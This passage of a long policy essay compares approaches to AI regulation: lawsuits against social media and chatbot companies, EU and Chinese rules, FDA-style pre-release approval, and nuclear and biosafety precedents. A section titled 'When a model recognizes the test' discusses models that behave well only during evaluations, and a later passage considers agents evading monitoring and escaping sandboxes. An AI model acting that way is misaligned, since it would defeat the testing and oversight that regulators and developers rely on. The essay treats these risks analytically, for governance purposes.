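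A suit over harmful design need not treat the defendant as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the parents of two boys killed in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, arguing that it encouraged teenagers to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case go ahead in 2021 because Snap's alleged fault lay in designing the filter, not in publishing anyone's message.

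Thousands of later suits apply this reasoning to endless feeds, automatic play and notifications. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user's mental health. The judge in that case had earlier ruled that a social media service was not a product, so the case went to the jury as a negligence claim. The plaintiffs therefore won on design without meeting the first step in the list, showing that the service is a product. In April Massachusetts' highest court let the state's suit over Instagram proceed, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) reports.

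Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* describes Meta's request to overturn the verdict on the ground that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform. The argument has some merit, since few people would keep scrolling without posts to see. But the feed's design can be separated from its content, because a feed that stopped every half hour would contain the same posts.

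In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made these cases harder to end early by ruling that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not a protection from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under it therefore cannot appeal immediately. Masnick and Beadon argue in *section 230*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* of long and expensive litigation for services of every size. A hobbyist who runs a discussion forum probably cannot afford years of legal fees, as Meta can.

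### Chatbots in court

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* (2026), by the plaintiffs' firm AWKO Law, recounts that he had become deeply involved with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had invested in the company. Her lawyers treated the app as a defective product.

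In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Wondrasek's *Beyond Section 230* therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as the first federal one to treat AI output as the company's own product. The judge also declined to decide at that stage whether the chatbot's words were protected speech, and had no reason to rule on Section 230. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the reasoning.

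With chatbots, an app's design will be harder to separate from the ideas it expresses than it was with social media. Instagram's designers choose how the feed scrolls, while users write the posts. A chatbot's developer chooses some features that are separate from the text, such as the age check, but the training that makes the chatbot flattering also produces its flattering sentences. Plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by saying that the company wrote the chatbot's words, but then the company may argue that they are suing over speech, which the Constitution protects.

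The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, brought a similar case against OpenAI. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer called this response "disturbing," saying Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." Misuse is a common defense in product cases, but it is weaker when the manufacturer could foresee the misuse. A company with many teenage users can foresee that some will be in distress.

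Other suits involve adults. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man who says the chatbot worsened his delusions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman obtained a court order to keep her ex-boyfriend's account locked after he allegedly used ChatGPT in stalking her. OpenAI also faces a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This case is the least like an ordinary product liability suit, such as one over a faulty toaster, because another person's crime directly caused the harm.

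States are now suing AI companies too. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported that month that the eight accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." A state suing under consumer protection law can often rely on misleading claims about safety, and may not need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. These suits are therefore a more serious threat to OpenAI than their legal theory might suggest.

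### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly covers software and AI systems, whether customers download them or use them online, but excludes free open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

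An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Three changes should help people harmed by AI.

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.
- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if they come from its updates, or from the product's ability to keep learning, while the product is under its control.

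After the last change, software companies can no longer easily avoid liability at the third step in the list above. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for suits over chatbots.

The directive may not cover harm from a chatbot's answers, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is software, and so a product, but if it gave the same advice, its maker would surely argue that the harm came from the information. The courts will have to decide whether to treat such advice as information or as a defect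 in the software.

### Rules for companions, and China's shortcut

Some states have passed laws on AI companions without waiting for the courts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs that a user may be suicidal, refer the person to crisis services, and remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires the operator to suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexual content. The California law lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them.

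These laws are narrow enough to enforce. An inspector can open an account as a 13-year-old and check whether the reminder appears after three hours. It is less certain that the reminders help, because many devoted users already know they are talking to software. Companion chatbots are also hard to define. California excludes customer service bots and some video game characters, but people confide in general assistants too, and a company cannot use a product's name to identify which users are lonely.

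China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, settled whether providers are hosts or authors by making them responsible as producers of online content. The measures build on earlier rules for websites and recommendation algorithms and apply the same political restrictions, including a ban on content that incites subversion of state power. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, fix the problem by retraining the model or other means, and report to the authorities.

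A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. European standards writers have not produced anything so exact for CV-screening tools, partly because, unlike the Chinese authorities, they doubt their right to decide what is acceptable.

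The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China. This exemption is reasonable because the law is about what the public reads. In December 2025 the regulator also published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. These would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and would require a human to take over if a user threatens suicide. American officials have arrived at a similar timed reminder, although they disagree with Chinese officials about free speech.

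### What comes first, and what gets left out

Regulators who think of AI as the next social media will focus first on protecting children, then on false or abusive content, deepfakes and emotional dependence. Congress took this approach in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The victims in such cases are identifiable, and the remedies are fairly clear.

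The comparison with social media is much less helpful when no person reads what an AI system produces. An agent that guesses a supplier's password has published nothing, so Section 230 neither protects its developer nor helps the supplier. An age check would not have kept OpenAI's experimental agents out of Hugging Face. The rules for large platforms apply based on the number of users. The suits require a person who has already been hurt, which raises the question of whether liability can deal with a catastrophe at all.

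Advocates for children can fairly answer that the harms they describe are happening now and are documented with names, dates and chat logs, whereas a permanent loss of control remains a forecast. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure shows how many vulnerable people a design decision can affect, but not that ChatGPT made anyone worse. Many were suffering before they opened it, and some may have found it helpful.

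Lawmakers can address both kinds of risk by passing a separate law for each. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes one bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models and another on harm to consumers. California has already done something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, on September 29, 2025, and SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, two weeks later.

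## Medicines: approval before sale

A jury can compensate a family only after a chatbot has harmed their child, whereas medicines law is meant to act before a product is sold. Under this system, called approval regulation, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the test results and approved the drug. This is much stricter than the self-assessment that EU law accepts for toasters and CV-screening tools.

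Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that approval regulation gives a regulator two powers. It can require a company to test its product, and it can block the product based on the results. Many laws include only the first power. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report certain test results on their most capable models but gave no official the power to refuse a release.

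Together, the two powers change how companies behave. A drug company runs more tests than it would choose to, because the FDA is harder to convince than its own managers. The company also wants to stay on good terms with the agency, since much of its future profit depends on drugs the FDA has yet to review.

### How a drug reaches the market

Suppose a company has developed a pill for migraine.

1. *Laboratory and animal tests.* The company looks for signs that the pill is poisonous. It then tells the FDA how it plans to test the pill on people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects.
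2. *Phase I.* Between 20 and 80 volunteers, usually healthy ones, take the pill so that researchers can find a safe dose.
3. *Phase II.* Up to several hundred migraine patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works.
4. *Phase III.* Several hundred to about 3,000 patients take part in larger trials, which usually compare the pill with a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. *Application.* The company sends the FDA its data and a proposed label. The agency aims to decide an ordinary application in about ten months.
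6. *Monitoring.* Once the pill is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. The FDA can require more trials, change the label or withdraw its approval.

The company has the burden of proof throughout, whereas for a toaster the burden falls on the inspector. If the evidence is unclear, the pill therefore stays off the market.

The FDA approves the pill for treating migraine, not for every possible use, so it can weigh the pill's harms against a specific benefit. Hair loss may be an acceptable side effect of a cancer drug that prolongs life, but probably not of a migraine pill. The company may not advertise the pill for other conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for them and often do.

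Monitoring, which happens after companies already have the approval they wanted, is the weakest step. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

### The disasters behind the FDA's powers

The FDA began with much weaker powers. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs on sale and remove bad ones, but companies did not need approval before selling a drug. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol.

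Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, began holding up an application for the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for better data. The drug was already on sale in Europe, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, few of them American.

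In 1962 Congress required explicit approval of new drugs and proof that they work. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the scandal over it did not obviously call for the second requirement. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and the scandal helped pass a bill he had already introduced.

The FDA's powers over drugs already on sale grew in a similar way. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had been on sale for five years, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A 2007 law then gave the FDA clearer authority to demand new studies and label changes after approval.

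### From algorithms to frontier models

In the 2016 article *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an expert federal agency for algorithms that would review the most dangerous ones before sale. Tutt argued that criminal law and private lawsuits would struggle with software that nobody fully understands. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes Tutt's two main comparisons in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024): complex drugs are "similar to black-box algorithms," and the crises that shaped the FDA resemble those that algorithms might cause.

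By 2023 the proposal had moved from algorithms in general to frontier models. At a Senate hearing that May, Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime, and Sam Altman suggested that a licensing agency could test, for example, whether a model can copy itself. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, published *Safe before sale*, which recommended requiring approval at several stages of a model's life, with the burden of proof on the developer. A 2024 Senate bill, described in MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, would have created a federal office to test frontier models before deployment, but Congress did not pass it.

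The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and calls "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor." It argues that FDA methods work best for a finished application. Software for detecting tumors in X-rays has a stated use, and researchers can compare its results with what doctors later find. The FDA already authorizes such software, and a 2022 law lets the maker update it without a new submission if the changes stay within an FDA-approved plan. But for a general model, it may be impossible to list the harms in advance, let alone test for them.

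The other lesson is that approval produces knowledge. According to the law professor Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute cites, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The 1962 requirement that companies prove their drugs work has few counterparts in AI policy, which concentrates on harm. This gap matters because an employer, for example, can hardly judge how many unfair rejections to tolerate from a CV-screening tool if nobody has shown that it picks better workers.

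### Where models differ from drugs

In their article, Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes approval regulation work for drugs and whether frontier models have the same features. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA, does not argue that approval regulation is a bad idea for AI.

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so a trial with 3,000 patients is informative about the next million. A model's risks, however, can change when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools. If every such change required a new approval, the regulator couldn't keep up, but if none did, the approval of a chatbot in January might cover an agent with a payment card in December. The FDA can also combine reports from patients who all took the same drug, whereas incident reports from many different versions of a model would be hard to combine.

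The AI industry also differs from the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the company deploying a model may not be the one that trained it, and may lack the access and expertise to test it properly. In medicine, doctors and insurers can decline to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA should not have approved, but nobody has a comparable role for AI agents.

The harms from AI are also much less certain than those from drugs. Researchers know that drugs can damage the liver, how to measure the damage and what tends to happen to the patient. For some AI risks, people can name the event but cannot assign it a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may be other risks that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can miss these, just as financial stress tests failed before 2008 because their designers had not included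 a severe enough fall in house prices.

A model may also harm people who have never used it, since it can help one person attack thousands, while a dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it. A drug that fails its trials does no harm if nobody takes it, but thieves could still use a model that the regulator had rejected, and some harm could come before anyone applied for approval. Refusing to approve a model therefore protects a country's citizens less than refusing a drug would, and Carpenter and Ezell think international coordination matters more for AI than for drugs.

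The regulator has to find out who is developing models. This may be feasible while training a frontier model requires an enormous data center, because the data center's owners can notice the training. It will become harder if training gets cheap enough for many small laboratories.

Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious of these problems are enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks, but that these problems are not necessarily permanent. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while testing methods improve. The FDA developed in roughly this way. Strict rules might also spread from one country to others, as happened when European drug regulators gradually moved toward the tougher American standards.

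The FDA often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, without waiting to learn whether patients live longer. Tumor size is a surrogate endpoint, which researchers can measure early in place of the outcome they care about. An AI regulator might similarly measure whether a model can break into computers, rather than wait for a catastrophic attack. Surrogates can mislead, though, as with drugs that shrink tumors but do not prolong life.

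The main weakness of this gradual approach, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a society may not recover from the worst AI disasters. The FDA took 56 years to get from the 1906 law to the 1962 one and learned from failures that killed hundreds of people rather than millions.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Even when a regulator knows exactly which failure to look for, it may need a surprising number of tests to show that the failure is rare. Suppose a model goes through *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

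(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When no failures occur in a series of trials, statisticians estimate the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut called the "rule of three." If none of the 3,000 patients in a large Phase III trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about a thousand people would have liver failure if a million took the drug, which is a good reason to keep monitoring drugs after approval.

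For an AI model that people use 100 million times a day, a low figure for a leading chatbot, the results look like this:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so a model that passes 3,000 trials may never fail, but the developer has not proved that it won't. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer would need about 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim. A hundred failures a day would be an excellent record if the failures were wrong birthdays, but a terrible one if they were usable instructions for making a virus more contagious.

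AI models are easier to test on a large scale than drugs, because a developer can ask a model three million short questions without recruiting patients. The answers still have to be graded, usually by another model, which makes mistakes of its own. Agents take much longer to test. If each trial is a two-day task, such as cutting a company's computing bill, three million trials take six million days of running time, or 600 days with 10,000 agents working at once.

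The trials must also resemble real use and be independent, because asking the same question in 3,000 slightly different ways may be closer to one trial than to 3,000.

### When a model recognizes the test

The rule of three fails completely if the model behaves well only because it detects a test. Patients can also respond to being in a trial, since a doctor's attention alone may make them feel better. Researchers deal with this by giving some patients a placebo and keeping secret who received it. But liver damage produces the same warning signs in a trial as anywhere else.

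In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell raised the concern that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests but not in deployment. This concern has since become more serious. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test, and mistakes only a fraction *q* of the trials for real use. Its failure rate in the trials is then *q* × *p*, where *p* is its failure rate in real use. A clean record over *n* trials limits *q* × *p* to 3/*n*, so the bound on *p* is 3/(*qn*), and the regulator usually does not know *q*. If the model recognizes 99 percent of the tests, *q* is 0.01, and 3,000 clean trials show only that it fails less than one time in ten in real use. If it recognizes all of them, no number of clean trials can put a limit on *p*.

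Car regulators have had this problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so the cars passed for years. Researchers in West Virginia found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers added the software deliberately, but a model might learn the same behavior in training without anyone intending it.

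An AI regulator could likewise study records of real use, make tests more realistic, or examine a model's internal workings for signs that it has recognized a test. These would all help, but records of real use exist only after people have started using the model, and approval is supposed to come before that.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration considered something like drug approval for AI models, despite having promised not to burden developers. Anthropic had announced in April that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which risky models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett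 Says* (2026)).

President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that this followed calls from his former AI adviser, David Sacks, and from technology executives. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes Trump's explanation: "I didn't like certain aspects of it."

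On June 2, Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models," with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Their developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release the models to other "trusted partners." The public release may come later. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

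Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed 90 days for review and that the licensing clause was new, but Tech Policy Press found the clause in the May draft too. The president probably had little choice. Another Just Security article argues that he could not have created a mandatory license without authority from Congress.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government stopped two models anyway. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the flaws it revealed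 were minor and that other public models could find them too.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in a June 30 letter, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including that it proactively find and address security risks.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company limited the launch to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that this should not become "the long-term default." Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to require its approval for each customer and to allow only about 20 at launch. The government approved a wider release on July 8.

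In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This exemption makes little sense by the standards of medicines law. A company can switch off a closed model in an evening, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall an open one, so a check before release matters more for open models.

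*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that all this amounts to licensing under another name. Adam Conner, who wrote it, noted that the framework was still secret in mid-October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). The description is fair with respect to the government's power over releases, but the system is a poor imitation of the FDA. The June order created a test but no power to block a release, and the export controls could block a release without a published test. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the 2026 arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system." When the FDA turns down a drug, by contrast, it sends the company a written list of the application's deficiencies.

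Calls for a proper approval law continued. In October Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed an FDA-style system on a podcast (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), reports him saying that a drug company must convince the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), the idea had come up at a closed briefing for senators that Hinton attended.

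On December 4 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a proposed law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. Its summary calls for independent safety testing before companies use or deploy systems that could enable cyberattacks, help people build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control, and for an outright ban on the most dangerous systems. The summary names no sponsor in Congress. The institute had already asked the Senate in 2024 for licensing and for auditors with the power to prohibit a release. The words "use or deploy" may be the most important part of the proposal, because an approval law that applied only to sales would not cover a model its developer kept in-house.

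### The case against approval

Opponents of approval most often object to the delay it causes. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted by the AI Now Institute, call approval a recipe for "technological stagnation." Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Delay can also make people less safe. OpenAI complained that its restricted launch kept GPT-5.6 from cyber defenders, who could have used it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

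AI develops much faster than medicine. If the length of task the best models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about a fifth during a 30-day review and nearly sevenfold in the ten months the FDA allows for an ordinary drug application. A model delayed by ten months might be badly out of date, at least if foreign competitors did not have to wait.

Critics of the FDA add that its officials have an incentive to be too slow. The victims of a bad drug they approve appear on television, but nobody can name the patients who died because a good drug came late. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year without making them noticeably better.

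These are strong arguments against copying the FDA's timetable, but weaker ones against approval itself. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Drug trials take years partly because bodies respond slowly, whereas a developer can run many AI tests at once. The FDA can also act quickly. It authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine based on a trial with more than 40,000 participants in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

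Opponents also worry about political abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any government will eventually use a "regulatory choke point" as a political tool. This fear is reasonable, because when the administration blocked Anthropic's models in June, it was already fighting the company in court over a defense contract. The institute prefers voluntary sharing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release since 2024.

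But those events also show that the government can block a release without an approval law. Anthropic itself says the government should have this power, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." A statute with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than blocking a release by letter. It would also bind developers who refuse to cooperate, which Just Security rightly identifies as the main failing of a voluntary scheme.

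A harder objection to requiring approval for AI models is that a general model has no single stated use. The FDA can weigh a migraine pill's harms against its benefits because the pill has one. No single ratio of harm to benefit covers everything a general model might be used for, and a regulator that demanded proof of safety for every use would never approve one.

One way around the problem is to require approval for one dangerous ability at a time. Just Security suggests starting with hacking, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't. This would be a sensible place to begin, but although a successful attack proves that the model can exploit the flaw, a failed one may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The test also wouldn't show whether a model might hack without being asked.

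The AI Now Institute would instead apply the FDA's methods mainly to finished applications, with documentation requirements for the models underneath. That would work well for X-ray software and fairly well for the CV-screening tool, but less well for an agent with a browser and a payment card, because its purpose is hardly more fixed than that of the model it runs on. For risks in the models themselves, the institute suggests looking to financial regulation. Others have proposed a body like FINRA, the private organization that supervises US securities brokers.

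## Nuclear safety, biosafety and finance: precedents chosen for catastrophe

The FDA gained its powers in response to a series of disasters, which is tolerable only if a country can survive them. People who fear much worse accidents with AI have therefore looked at industries whose regulators try to prevent even a first disaster, or to keep one firm's failure from bringing down the rest. They have borrowed four main tools from nuclear plants, laboratories and finance: hazard levels that determine which safeguards a site needs, a written safety argument that the operator makes in advance, prompt incident reporting, and examiners who work inside the firm.

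Most of these tools apply before anyone sells a product. A laboratory needs the right equipment as soon as a dangerous virus arrives, and a power company needs a license before it loads fuel into a reactor. AI rules of this kind could cover a model that never leaves its developer's computers.

Regulators can also learn about problems before anyone is injured. An American nuclear plant must report the most urgent events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour, even if they harmed nobody. The commission also stations its own inspectors at the plants. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they give inspectors more to learn from. Some US states now make AI developers report certain incidents too.

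### How to argue that a reactor is safe

A power company can't prove that its reactor is safe enough just by running it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such damage (by the statistical "rule of three"), more than all the world's power reactors have run.

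Engineers instead break the accident into steps and estimate each one. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once in 20 years, and has two backup diesel generators that each fail to start once in 50 attempts. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is:

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/50,000

A plant can test its backup generators every month, so engineers can estimate how often all of them would fail at once without waiting 50,000 years to find out. But the estimate is only sound if the generators fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have badly understated the risk.

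An AI developer might similarly multiply the chance that its monitoring misses an agent's escape attempt by the chance that the agent's sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, fails to stop it. But nobody has good estimates of either number, and the failures may not be independent, since a model capable enough to evade the monitoring may also be capable enough to escape the sandbox. A written safety argument would still be useful because the developer would have to state which safeguards it relies on, and outsiders could then challenge the weakest one.

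### Forty-three works on the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons on governing AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and followed up their references. The review includes only works that are mainly about AI risks or governance, make recommendations, and engage properly with a nuclear case or theory. It sorts them into four problem areas.

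Some works study the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. He concludes that an AI company should not put off safety research until just before it builds something dangerous, because its rivals would probably be close behind and leave it little time.

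Other works are about rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which the threat of sabotage deters any country from trying to dominate the others with superintelligent AI.

A third group of works proposes international institutions, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Because software would be hard for inspectors to monitor, several of these works suggest controlling advanced chips, much as governments control uranium.

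The newest group deals with safety rules within one country, and Hatz finds it fairly optimistic. One proposal, "affirmative safety," would require developers to show that certain risks are below a preset threshold. Another draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator liable for accidents, caps that liability and requires insurance.

Critics usually object that AI is too different from nuclear technology. A thief can copy a model's weights over the internet, whereas stealing plutonium means physically moving it. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI. Experts also still disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the destructive power of an atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima.

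Hatz replies that these critics overlook most uses of the analogy. It can provide vocabulary for describing a problem, a warning about what failed, or a precedent that makes bold proposals respectable. In Hatz's view, none of these requires the close similarity that copying a policy would.

Citing a precedent works best in defense of bold proposals. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, so a similar idea for AI is at least not absurd. But a precedent doesn't show that a bold idea is wise. In 1950 the US Navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and that precedent wouldn't justify a similar proposal today.

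Vocabulary can mislead more than Hatz acknowledges. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can recognize a missile launch. A government would find it much harder to tell when a rival's training run had become dangerous. The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" makes this difference easy to miss.

Warnings from past cases also depend on similarity, though the technologies themselves need not be alike. One work in the review argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. This applies to AI only if China would see an American proposal in the same way, which seems likely enough. However, the finding that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle to monitor software depends mostly on facts about software, and could be reached without knowing about the IAEA.

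The sample probably favors the analogy too, since critics who think nuclear history is irrelevant are unlikely to write about it in the detail that Hatz required. And the reply does not help people who want to copy a policy such as hazard levels, for which the differences still matter.

### Biosafety levels and their AI versions

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health publish guidelines that sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels.

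| Level | Example | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | An ordinary bench and a sink for washing hands |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Limited access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that might release droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows only into the laboratory, and respirators where necessary |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

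The right biosafety level depends on how easily a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists, and what the researchers plan to do with it.

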